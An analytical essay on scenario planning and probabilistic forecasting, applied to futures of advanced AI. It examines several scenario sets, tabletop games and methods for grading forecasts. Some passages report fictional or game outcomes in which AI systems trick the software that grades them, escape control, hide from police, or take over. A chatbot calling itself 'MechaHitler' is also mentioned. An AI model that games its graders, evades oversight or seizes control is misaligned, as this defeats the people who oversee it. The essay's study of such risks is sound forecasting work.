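Planners who avoid probabilities usually ask for "plausible" futures because they believe this makes people think more broadly. Derbyshire and colleagues tested that belief in 2021 with 264 graduates recruited online. Participants saw diagrams of what might drive British house prices and COVID-19 deaths in England, along with the current figures. They then gave a high and a low future value for each. Some had to give "surprising" values, some "plausible" ones and some "probable" ones.

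The typical house price at the time was about £264,000. The table shows the average gap between participants' high and low values for the following year.

| Word in the question | Simple diagram | Complex diagram |
|---|---|---|
| "Surprising" | £174,000 | £213,000 |
| "Plausible" | £100,000 | £83,000 |
| "Probable" | £66,000 | £85,000 |

"Surprising" produced much wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable". The study's abstract reports no significant difference between those last two words, but the detailed results include a small one for house prices (p = 0.039), which came entirely from the simple diagram. For COVID-19 deaths, there was no significant difference between them, and "surprising" again gave the widest ranges on average, although a few enormous guesses strongly influenced that average.

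If most people take "plausible" to mean roughly the same as "probable", a planner who asks for plausible futures may get probable ones without the numbers. But the experiment measured only the width of the ranges, not their usefulness, and anyone can make a range wide enough to include what happens. The participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas real scenario exercises involve groups of specialists and can last for days.

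### Letting software choose the futures

Abdelwahed and colleagues try to widen the set of futures with their program, Polyscene. An analyst describes the actors, what they want, which events are possible and what each event requires. The program then searches every sequence of events up to a chosen length and returns one storyline for each different outcome it can reach, without ranking the storylines by likelihood.

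In a simplified version of Shell's problem, the outcomes depend on whether the oil producers stay united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. With at most three events, 14 sequences are possible, including one in which nothing happens. The program rejects a sequence if, for example, it leaves the oil importer neither better nor worse off, or if a war starts and nobody responds. Two storylines remain. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers split and the importer's economy grows.

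Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the program to possible wars among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. With up to five events, the program found eight outcomes. Across them, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war at least once. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had exchanged attacks (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

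Someone who picked five pairs at random would have only about a 2% chance of including all three. But that is too easy a comparison, because in 2021 anyone who followed the news could have named several of these pairs as likely enemies. The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the result as an illustration rather than a standalone test. Some of the storylines reach the right outcome by an odd route. In the one that ends with war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for support against Russia. (In the real war, Iran supplied drones to Russia.)

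The program was less successful with shipping. It included the diversion of ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but the cause was a blocked canal instead of attacks on ships. It missed the factory stoppages that followed because reaching them took more than five events. It also couldn't include the cargo that one shipping line moved across Panama by rail during a drought, because the model had no railway.

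The number of futures that include a particular war is a poor guide to how likely that war is. War between Russia and the United States appears in two of the eight futures, and war between Russia and Ukraine in only one. Peace among all six countries doesn't appear at all, because the program is designed to leave out the future everyone already expects.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

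The evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is weak. Derbyshire and colleagues call it "widely used but undertested", and Abdelwahed and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found mixed evidence on whether it counters biases such as tunnel vision. In a more encouraging example, transport experts chose more flexible investments after a scenario workshop, but nobody yet knows whether their choices were better.

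Derbyshire and colleagues estimate that a convincing test would need several hundred knowledgeable people, working in comparable teams for several days. Even then, researchers might have to wait years to find out which teams had decided well. There is even less evidence on whether probabilities help. Millett lists many advantages from his own projects, but reports no comparison with similar organisations that used the same scenarios without probabilities.

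## How do recent AI scenarios show more than one path?

Most writers of AI scenarios have followed Wack's example and left out probabilities. Of four recent projects that show several paths to advanced AI, only one comes with a probability for any of its paths.

GO-Science published five scenarios for 2030 in June 2026. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends one path and sketches four others. The same team runs tabletop exercises, games in which people play presidents, company leaders and AI systems. Most of the games start from a similar situation, and the players decide the ending.

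| | What makes the paths differ | Could one future follow two paths? | Probabilities | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | Scores on six uncertainties | Yes, in part | None | Same headings for all five |
| CFG | Pace and concentration of AI development, then a fork | Not both endings of one scenario | None | A dated story for each ending |
| *AI 2040* | A choice by the US president | One plan can turn into another | For Plan A | One long story, several short ones |
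| Tabletop exercises | Players' decisions | No | None | About a year of events per game |

### Five British futures

GO-Science scored each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. These are the scores for Slow Burn, the least disruptive scenario.

| Uncertainty | Score | Situation in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work |
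| Distribution and access | 3 | The US lead is narrow, and open models are catching up |
| Security | 4 | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
| Adoption | 1 | Many people use AI, but few give it much autonomy |
| Labour displacement | 1 | Job losses fall mainly on junior and routine roles |
| Global cooperation | 3 | Rivalry continues without serious escalation |

The writers then had to explain how the world got there. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data for specialised work are scarce and current designs have reached their limits. The AI market falls in 2028, which slows British growth without causing a recession. Open Frontier has the same capability score, but in that scenario a geopolitical conflict has disrupted supply chains, and cheap open models have spread so widely that attackers usually outpace defenders. An official who reads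 both can see that slower progress needn't mean less harm.

A score of 1 stands for the lowest outcome GO-Science considered plausible by 2030. For capability, even that score means AI much better than today's. None of the five futures has AI staying at its 2026 level, and there is no residual branch to cover that possibility for readers who think it could happen.

GO-Science says its scenarios don't exclude one another and that the world could move from one to another. Six uncertainties with five scores each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so the real future will almost certainly match none of the five scenarios exactly. It might combine Slow Burn's labour market with Open Frontier's cheap models. Probabilities for the five scenarios therefore wouldn't have to add up to 100%, and they would mean little until someone decided how closely the future had to match a scenario to count.

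The scenarios fall into three mutually exclusive groups. By 2030, AI progress has slowed (two scenarios), continued on its recent trend (two) or taken off (one). A reader could sensibly divide 100% probability among these groups. But a reader who leans towards equal shares would give a take-off 33% if they counted groups and 20% if they counted scenarios.

Likelihoods were outside the project's scope, and GO-Science argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. Yet its key findings include some judgements about likelihood. For example, it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the forefront, so GO-Science has in effect judged that scenario less likely without giving a number.

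Inclusion in the set doesn't show how likely a scenario is either, because GO-Science chose scenarios for good reasons unrelated to probability. When it built its first set in 2023, experts voted for the five most diverse and informative scenarios on a shortlist of 13. For the 2026 set, it added Augmented Growth, in which AI brings an economic boom and many new jobs, to better balance risks and opportunities.

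All five scenarios also leave out any policy response from the British government, so that officials can add one and ask what would change. Each scenario therefore assumes that the government does nothing, which almost certainly won't happen. The assumption is also hard to maintain, because in Augmented Growth allied countries agree on shared safety standards, and Britain is presumably one of them.

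### Two endings for each opening

CFG introduces its scenarios with two variables: whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual, and whether one actor dominates AI development or several compete. These variables allow only four combinations. CFG has five scenarios because the team worked with nine yes-or-no factors, including whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding AI safety agreement.

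Nine such factors produce 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG says the team removed the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. Some of the futures removed as irrelevant were quite believable. For example, the team left out the possibility that powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Powerful open models lead to disaster in these stories because of how CFG chose the stories, so readers can learn very little about open models from that pattern.

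Another of CFG's rules may have excluded more futures than the team intended. The rule was that no developer could be a year ahead of all its competitors if the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless there was an international agreement. Taken literally, this also rules out a future in which a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone else.

CFG's Plateau scenario shows how CFG builds a fork. By 2026 high-quality data is running short, AI systems have learned to trick the software that grades them, and investors are losing interest. At the start of 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with a training run that uses five times more computing power than any public model has used.

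In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but cheap, useful AI keeps spreading, and most people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Rivals discover how FrontierAI did it, and another company, OmniAI, releases a similar model that anyone can download. By December 2027, a research group has broken the model's safeguards without damaging its performance. Hackers then use it to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments.

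The training run is uncertain and important enough to be a good place for a fork, and people could later check which way it went. It either pays off or it doesn't, so no future can contain both endings. But the two endings don't cover every future that follows from the run. OmniAI might keep its model private, for example, or its safeguards might hold. Suppose the run has a 30% chance of success, and each of three further steps (rivals learn the method, OmniAI releases its model, someone breaks the safeguards) has a 60% chance if the earlier ones have happened:

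0.3 × 0.6³ ≈ 6%

A reader who takes the fork as a choice between winter and mayhem may give mayhem the whole 30%.

In CFG's early version of Arms Race, the rivalry between the United States and China led to acute conflict. Experts suggested that the two countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so CFG wrote both endings. Readers can learn something about the real uncertainty from a fork at a point where informed people disagree. They would learn more if CFG had also reported how many experts expected each ending.

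CFG considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions that lead to it. It did publish figures within the scenarios, such as scores on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI does machine-learning research. In Take-off, the scenario with the most rapid AI progress, the score for the end of 2025 was 1.21, which was also the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Those forecasters therefore saw about an even chance that AI would score higher on RE-Bench that year than it does in Take-off. CFG mentions the match in an appendix, but readers of the main stories could easily assume Take-off is an extreme case.

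CFG describes its scenarios in fairly equal detail, giving each one its own list of assumptions and two dated endings. However, "Decentralised mayhem" is nearly twice as long as "A bright winter". This difference may be hard to avoid, because a crisis has more events to describe than a quiet year.

### One recommended path

In *AI 2040*, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, and the new president has to choose what to do about it. A flowchart at that point shows five plans.

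| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race to automate AI research |
| C | Slows down by a few months at most, to stay ahead of China |
| B | Slows down in the same way and also sabotages Chinese AI |
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down, which each side can verify |
| S | Shuts advanced AI development down |

The main story follows Plan A. From 2029 the two countries prevent runaway automated research, make the work in their AI research centres public, and build new data centres that a rival could destroy if the deal collapsed. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development when AI matches top human experts. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a dividend paid to every citizen supports the rest.

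Plans B, C and D get only short scenarios. In all three, as Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. This makes the team's argument for verification very clear, but it leaves out futures in which the United States offers inspections and China still refuses a deal. Some critics discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) consider such a refusal likely, because they think China would reject any deal that kept it permanently behind.

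The five plans don't fully exclude one another. Kokotajlo said that a president could start with B, C or D, or fall back on one of them after talks failed. He also said there were too many possible deals to fit on the flowchart. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement named another missing path, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The commenter thought this would be a popular promise in an election about AI.

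According to the summary by 80,000 Hours, the authors give "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review, writing as one of the modellers, gave the deal around a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening before 2040. If the 5–20% and 50% estimates refer to the same deal, the chance that governments make it and keep it until 2040 is about 2.5–10%. They may not, because the summary doesn't explain how similar "something like it" has to be. The 80–95% left over from the first estimate includes Plans B, C, D and S and everything missing from the flowchart, and a policymaker would want to know how it is divided among them.

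A recommendation can be sound even if it is unlikely to be followed. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. The date of the deal in *AI 2040* is a more serious problem. Governments agree in 2029 to restrain the automation of AI research, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median for its full automation was the end of 2028. By his estimate, there is about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated before the year of the deal. *AI 2027*, by contrast, was set earlier than its lead author's median.

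### Testing a policy with a story

The AI Futures Project recommends testing AI policies with "scenario scrutiny". Someone who proposes a policy writes a believable, step-by-step story in which governments adopt it and it works. If the story needs a miracle, or a step that nobody can describe, the policy needs more work.

*AI 2040* applies this test to the team's own proposal, and readers have already found a weakness. In the story, the United States goes straight to a deal with China. After hearing from a variety of people, Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He thinks that would be more plausible and a better strategy, since China would have more reason to take the offer seriously.

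Officials can use GO-Science's scenarios for a different test, trying one policy in several futures that nobody designed for it. Suppose Britain considers a licence for companies that release powerful open models. In Slow Burn, defences mostly keep up with attacks, so the licence might cost more than it saves. In Open Frontier, the danger is much greater, but the usual open models outside the United States and Europe are Chinese, so a British licence would not cover many of the developers. Scenario scrutiny can show that a policy could work, and this test can show how much its success depends on the future policymakers had in mind.

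The main objection to scenario scrutiny is that writers give their favourite plan the fullest and kindest story. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes a critic who says it is easy to design a scenario that favours one outcome and warns that detail can create "a false sense of coherence". It replies that Plan A will obviously never happen exactly as written and that the value lies in the planning. That is a reasonable defence of writing the story, but it doesn't settle whether the comparison between the plans is fair.

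The comparison between Plan A and the other plans seems uneven. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, America makes the mistake that ruins the talks. Readers therefore compare Plan A carried out well with other plans carried out badly. Alexander suggests using Plan A as a minimum standard for politicians' visions for AI, but a politician with a better policy and no story might fail that test.

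Another problem is that readers can't easily tell advice from prediction. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on Plan A while the team was writing it, called this "selective optimism". Kokotajlo's rule is that everything except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow from them, and a supplement explains which is which. But he admitted to 80,000 Hours that the team could have been clearer. In the story, for example, the United States pays foreigners a smaller dividend than its own citizens. The team recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but the smaller amount is what it thinks would realistically happen, and it would like foreigners to get more. Mowshowitz replies that any story has to choose one path and mix hope with realism, and that telling no story would be worse.

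The team could make the comparison fairer by writing each plan twice at the same length, once with competent leaders and once without. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is already close to a successful Plan C, and side stories in *AI 2040* show Plan A going wrong, for instance when regulators approve a dangerous AI.

### A hundred games

In a tabletop exercise, different people make each side's decisions, so no single writer controls the plot. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team had run about 100 of these exercises. Most begin a few months before AI companies automate AI research, in the world of *AI 2027* or a version set a year or more later. Players do what they think their characters would do. Six or seven turns cover about a year.

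These games usually end with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they wanted to, because humans trying to beat other humans have put them in charge of more and more. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they couldn't make the next generation safe and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster. In another, the AIs did what they were meant to do, and the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

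About four games stopped at the same standoff. Most countries had shut down their data centres because a rogue AI had escaped, and they were slowly rebuilding AI together. The United States, China or both had a secret project with a small number of smuggled chips. The rogue AI was hiding from the police by moving between collections of laptops. Time ran out before anyone could see who would win. The result is valuable because it recurred without anyone planning it, and a scenario writer could reasonably give it a branch.

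That branch came up in about four games out of 100, but this doesn't justify giving it a 4% probability. Even if the games were random draws from the real future, four cases would be consistent with a true frequency of about 1% to 10%. They aren't random draws, because the same team designed them all. Some were also part of the research for *AI 2027*, so it isn't surprising that their plots often resemble it. Every count also depends on where the games start. A game that begins just before the automation of AI research can't show how likely the world is to reach that point.

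In many games, the ending depends largely on whether the AIs are misaligned. The person playing the AIs decides this based on what seems likely or interesting, so the share of games that end in takeover isn't an estimate of its real probability. Suppose the AI players choose misalignment in 60 games out of 100, and AI takes over in 45 of those 60 (75%). Misaligned AIs then take over in 45% of all the games. But if the real chance of misalignment were 20%, and everything else went as in the games, the chance of takeover by a misaligned AI would be 20% × 75% = 15%.

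The team has also played about ten games that begin with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A. These have gone much better on average, but in roughly two of them, as Kokotajlo remembers it, governments limited computing power without making research public, and safety research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Those two games are useful evidence about what the plan needs. The better average is only weak evidence about the plan's chances, because each of these games starts after an informal agreement with China, and Kokotajlo considers any major deal with China unlikely.

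## How can forecasters put numbers on branches and check them later?

*AI 2027* explains how the theft of an AI model feeds an arms race but gives no probability for the theft. A forecaster might give such a theft a 15% chance by the end of 2027 without explaining its consequences. Researchers have tried several ways to combine a story's causes and order of events with numbers that people can check.

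### What forecasts of AGI lack

In an April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues describe four main quantitative methods. Surveys ask AI researchers for dates or probabilities. Platforms such as Metaculus combine the predictions of many volunteers. Some models estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when developers will have it, and other studies extend trends in what AI systems can do. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked it.

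Forecasters are calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions, but nobody has a record on the arrival of AGI, and skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to it. In one tournament, experts and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate) still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

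Sarma and colleagues also think policymakers ignore forecasts partly because a single probability doesn't show whether any decision would change it. They recommend conditional questions, such as how different levels of investment or a diplomatic agreement would change the date of AGI. The answers would put numbers on a scenario's branches.

### From one number to a tree

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) developed a method for this called the conditional tree. A forecaster starts with a distant outcome, chooses earlier events that people will be able to observe, and estimates the outcome's probability with and without each event. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, call the outcome U and the early event c. As in Godet's cross-impact method, the branches must combine to give the overall probability:

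P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The early event is that, by the end of 2027, a leading AI company could dismiss all its programmers without slowing down. The forecaster thinks this has a 40% chance and would raise the probability of AGI by 2030 to 85%. Without it, the probability would be 35%:

0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 35% = 55%

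Someone who expects good news to raise a forecast must also expect its absence to lower it.

The tree also shows which events are worth watching. The next table uses invented numbers to compare the first event with a more dramatic one.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance of the event | AGI by 2030 if it happens | AGI by 2030 if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company could do without its programmers | 40% | 85% | 35% | 19% |
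| A new design cuts the computing power needed by 99% | 2% | 95% | 54% | 1% |

The second event would change the forecast more if it happened, but it probably won't, and its absence teaches the forecaster almost nothing. The last column is based on what FRI calls the value of information. It measures how far each answer would move the forecast, then averages the two distances according to how likely the answers are:

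VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is a standard measure of the distance between a new probability q and an old probability p:

D(q, p) = q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Dividing the result by the value of learning the outcome itself gives a percentage. An event that revealed for certain whether AGI would arrive by 2030 would score 100%.

### Seventy-five warning signs

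Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, mostly for about an hour each, and asked them to name events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding whether each event had happened.

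Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question on the full list, then around 20 minutes on each of 13 selected questions. Eleven experts each judged a few of the 13, chosen at random. At the start, the average probability of extinction was 0.25% among the superforecasters and about 17% among the experts.

Among the questions due by 2030, the highest-ranked in both groups was whether AI systems would be preventing a substantial number of people from doing things such as voting, moving freely, using the internet or accessing their money. The superforecasters' average score for this question was 3.6% of the maximum, but most of that came from one person.

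That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Since 0.5% × 10% is 0.05%, half of the extinction risk this forecaster saw was in scenarios where the event happens. The question scored 25% of the maximum for them. Three of the other seven forecasters said the event wouldn't change their estimate, and one said it would lower theirs.

FRI also compared its questions with popular ones from two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, FRI's were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison slightly favors the new method because people choose popular questions out of their own interest, not to be informative about extinction. The scores also measure how much a handful of people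 expect to change their minds. Nobody can check whether they do until the questions start to resolve, and even then they might change their minds for bad reasons.

Seven of the superforecasters also completed a full tree with four yes-or-no questions. These have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of answers, which exclude one another and cover every possibility. Each forecaster gave the 16 branches probabilities that added up to 100%, then estimated the chance of extinction in each. The general formula is the same as before, with more terms:

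P(U) = P(S₁) × P(U | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(U | S₂) + … + P(S₁₆) × P(U | S₁₆)

The group would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as it did at the time if all four warning signs appeared, and 0.3 times as likely if none did.

This format prevents the branches from totaling 158%, as they did in Tetlock's Canadian exercise. But the average probability of extinction was 0.94% with this format, compared with 0.25% in the main survey the previous July. Two of the seven forecasters had raised their estimates about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have persuaded them. If thinking through the scenarios was responsible, branching may have inflated the estimates even though the branches added up correctly.

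In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), anyone can now forecast four of the warning signs and the chance of extinction given each one. The series is due to close in July 2100.

### Clusters of short questions

Conditional trees start from a single outcome. To connect forecasts to whole scenarios, Scoblic and Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting, two methods that people had often treated as incompatible.

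The proposal deals with a problem that Tetlock, Scoblic and the psychologist Barbara Mellers had noticed in forecasting tournaments. A question precise enough to score is usually too narrow to matter much by itself. CSET's *Future Indices* gives the example of tensions between the United States and China, which a government cares about but nobody can measure directly. Tetlock's answer was to ask a cluster of short-term questions whose answers together make one scenario look more or less plausible. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Scoblic, describes the clusters as groups of testable hypotheses.

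To see how a cluster works, suppose a planner has only two scenarios, fast and slow AI progress, and considers them equally likely. Each of three questions has a 70% chance of a "yes" if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. One "yes" raises the probability of the fast scenario from 50% to 64%. Three raise it to 84%, provided that the questions give independent evidence:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.4³) ≈ 84%

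If all three measure the same thing, such as one company's sales, the right answer is still 64%. A long cluster can therefore make a planner much too confident. This example also assumes that the two scenarios cover every possible future. A real planner would need a residual branch for futures nobody has described, and would have to guess how often each question comes out "yes" in them.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026) describes a procedure for doing this. Planners write scenarios as usual, then break each into the forces behind it and the signals that would show those forces at work. They turn the signals into questions, keep the most informative ones, and ask forecasters for probabilities. When a question has a surprising outcome, they revise the scenarios. In GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, for example, scarce computing power is one of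 the forces that slow AI after 2028. A signal would be that the largest training runs stop growing, and the question would be whether any training run will exceed a given size by a given date.

The evidence for this approach is thin. Tetlock and Mellers led the team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence, which is good reason to think that skilled people can answer short questions accurately. It is much less clear that clusters help planners choose between scenarios. Agachi and colleagues present their method as exploratory. FRI's comparison is the closest to a trial, but it tested how to choose questions, not whether the answers improved anyone's decisions.

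### Why a storyline has no score

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

A storyline without a probability can't be scored, because the formula needs one. Treating it as a forecast of 100% would give almost every detailed story the worst possible score of 1. Adding the writer's real estimate hardly helps. If one writer gives their exact story a 1% chance and another gives theirs 0.1%, and neither story happens, the scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both are almost perfect, because it is easy to predict correctly that a very detailed story won't come true.

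Separate claims within a story are easier to grade, especially if each has a date and a probability. A writer who gave 20 claims a 60% chance each and got 12 right did as well as expected. Readers who never saw the probabilities might notice eight mistakes and call the scenario a failure. But the claims are not independent, because many of them will fail together if AI progress is slower than the writer assumed.

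Another limitation is that people can score a conditional forecast only if its condition is met. If no AI company can do without its programmers by the end of 2027, nobody can score the 85% forecast in the earlier tree. A forecaster could be badly wrong about every branch that doesn't happen without anyone finding out.

Graders also have to leave claims unscored until they can be settled. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, by a different writer, marks that claim "open". It marks as "wrong" Aschenbrenner's claim that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable advantage, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind.

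### Measuring a story's speed

The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario differently, by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo describe writing a detailed path, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it and at what speed, and then adjusting the forecast to match. A speed of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

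A February 2026 assessment found that the measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though individual results varied a lot.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
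| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Most of the descriptive predictions held up. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, the agents struggled to find users, and coding agents took on more work by themselves. Some of these predictions were easy to make, and the team admitted that one long passage on how companies train AI was already true when it was published.

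Forecasters outside the *AI 2027* team also overestimated a benchmark score and underestimated revenue. In the survey discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents expected the best score on the same coding test to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They expected AI companies' combined revenue to be about half of what it was.

The 65% figure depends heavily on how the team combined its results. It grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gave speeds between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI can do. That is a sensible reason, but the choice between 65% and 84% changes the projected date by 11 months.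 In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029. At 84%, it would take 38 months and arrive in June 2028.

The team adjusted its dates further because it expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. Its revised dates for the takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

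By August 2026 the team put the speed at roughly 70–90%, again depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Some of the increase may have come about because the new assessment dropped older predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the disappointing coding score. The assessment also recorded misses: surveys showed no rise in the importance the public gave to AI, and the team saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the story in mid-2026.

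### Authors as graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet and reported the averages they rejected, so outsiders can redo the calculations. They also chose a headline figure that made their scenario look slower than the rejected averages did. They were more open than most forecasters, but openness can't remove every problem with grading one's own work.

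One problem is deciding what the prediction was. The team published a graph showing how it expected the length of coding tasks AI could complete to grow, and later found an error in it. Progress was running at 66% of the pace predicted by the published curve, the only one readers had seen in 2025, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the curve the team says its model should have produced.

Forecasters may also revise their estimate of the starting point. In the story, AI was already speeding up AI research somewhat in early 2025. The team later lowered its estimate of that early speed-up, after a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was then close to its original estimate for early 2025, which made it look as if there had been little progress in between. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) said that this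 arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

Loose wording leaves even more to the grader's judgment. *AI 2027* predicted that ordinary use would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted and threatened users. In 2025 a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". The team listed this as a possible counterexample but noted that the prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and it was unclear how much users had encouraged this. Another reader complained that the story described models as "frequently updated" without saying how often. An independent grader would face the same ambiguities but have less reason to resolve them in the story's favour.

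Measuring speed also assumes that events are following the scenario's path. A speed of 65% could describe steady progress or a fast start followed by a halt. Both would have the same one-year average but lead to very different futures. Lifland and Kokotajlo do check whether events are "veering off", but that is a judgement, and people who spent more than a year writing the scenario may not be the best people to make it.

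### Broad timelines and the current spread

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for "broad timelines". In his view, nobody has enough evidence to narrow the arrival of transformative AI down to a few years, so people should plan for both early and late dates. He thinks experts should speak up before they are sure, because policymakers need partial evidence when the stakes are this high. He suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

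That sentence is less vivid than a story set in 2027, but it is close to what the story's authors believe. A reader of Ord's argument compared the difference to planning a project. Someone may expect a job to take six months but, when asked to list the steps, produce a four-month plan because the list, like *AI 2027*, leaves out unexpected delays. The four-month plan is easier to discuss and criticise, while the six-month estimate is better for deciding when to promise delivery.

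A broad forecast is also harder to test. If someone gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2028 and 2060, it may take decades to check the forecast. Forecasters can address this by stating what their distribution implies for the next year or two, including for events other than AGI.

The AI Futures Project published its latest timelines update in August 2026. One of its methods starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that AI could replace them entirely at a speed-up of about 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI could replace programmers in May 2028. But he considered a present speed-up as low as 1.04 barely possible. From that starting point, the same growth rate would take 44 months to reach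 19, which moves the date to April 2030.

The forecasts below are among the most recent from each group, and they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | AI research is fully automated | Median: end of 2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | AI could replace a company's programmers | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
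| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by the platform's own criteria | Median: about 2033 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | AI matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Median: January 2035 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median: 2047 |

Different definitions of AGI explain part of the spread. Metaculus needs criteria that someone can check, which probably makes its version of AGI easier to reach than the survey's. The survey is also three years old, and its median date was 13 years earlier than the previous survey's. But people who agree on a definition still disagree about dates, and a single forecaster can be very unsure. Halstead's numbers leave a 20% chance that AI still can't replace a company's programmers in January 2035, whereas in *AI 2027* it can by early 2027.

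The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The team had not stated this assumption clearly before. If a government does step in, a late arrival will not show whether the forecasts were wrong.

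## How can a scenario be written so that its probability stays clear?

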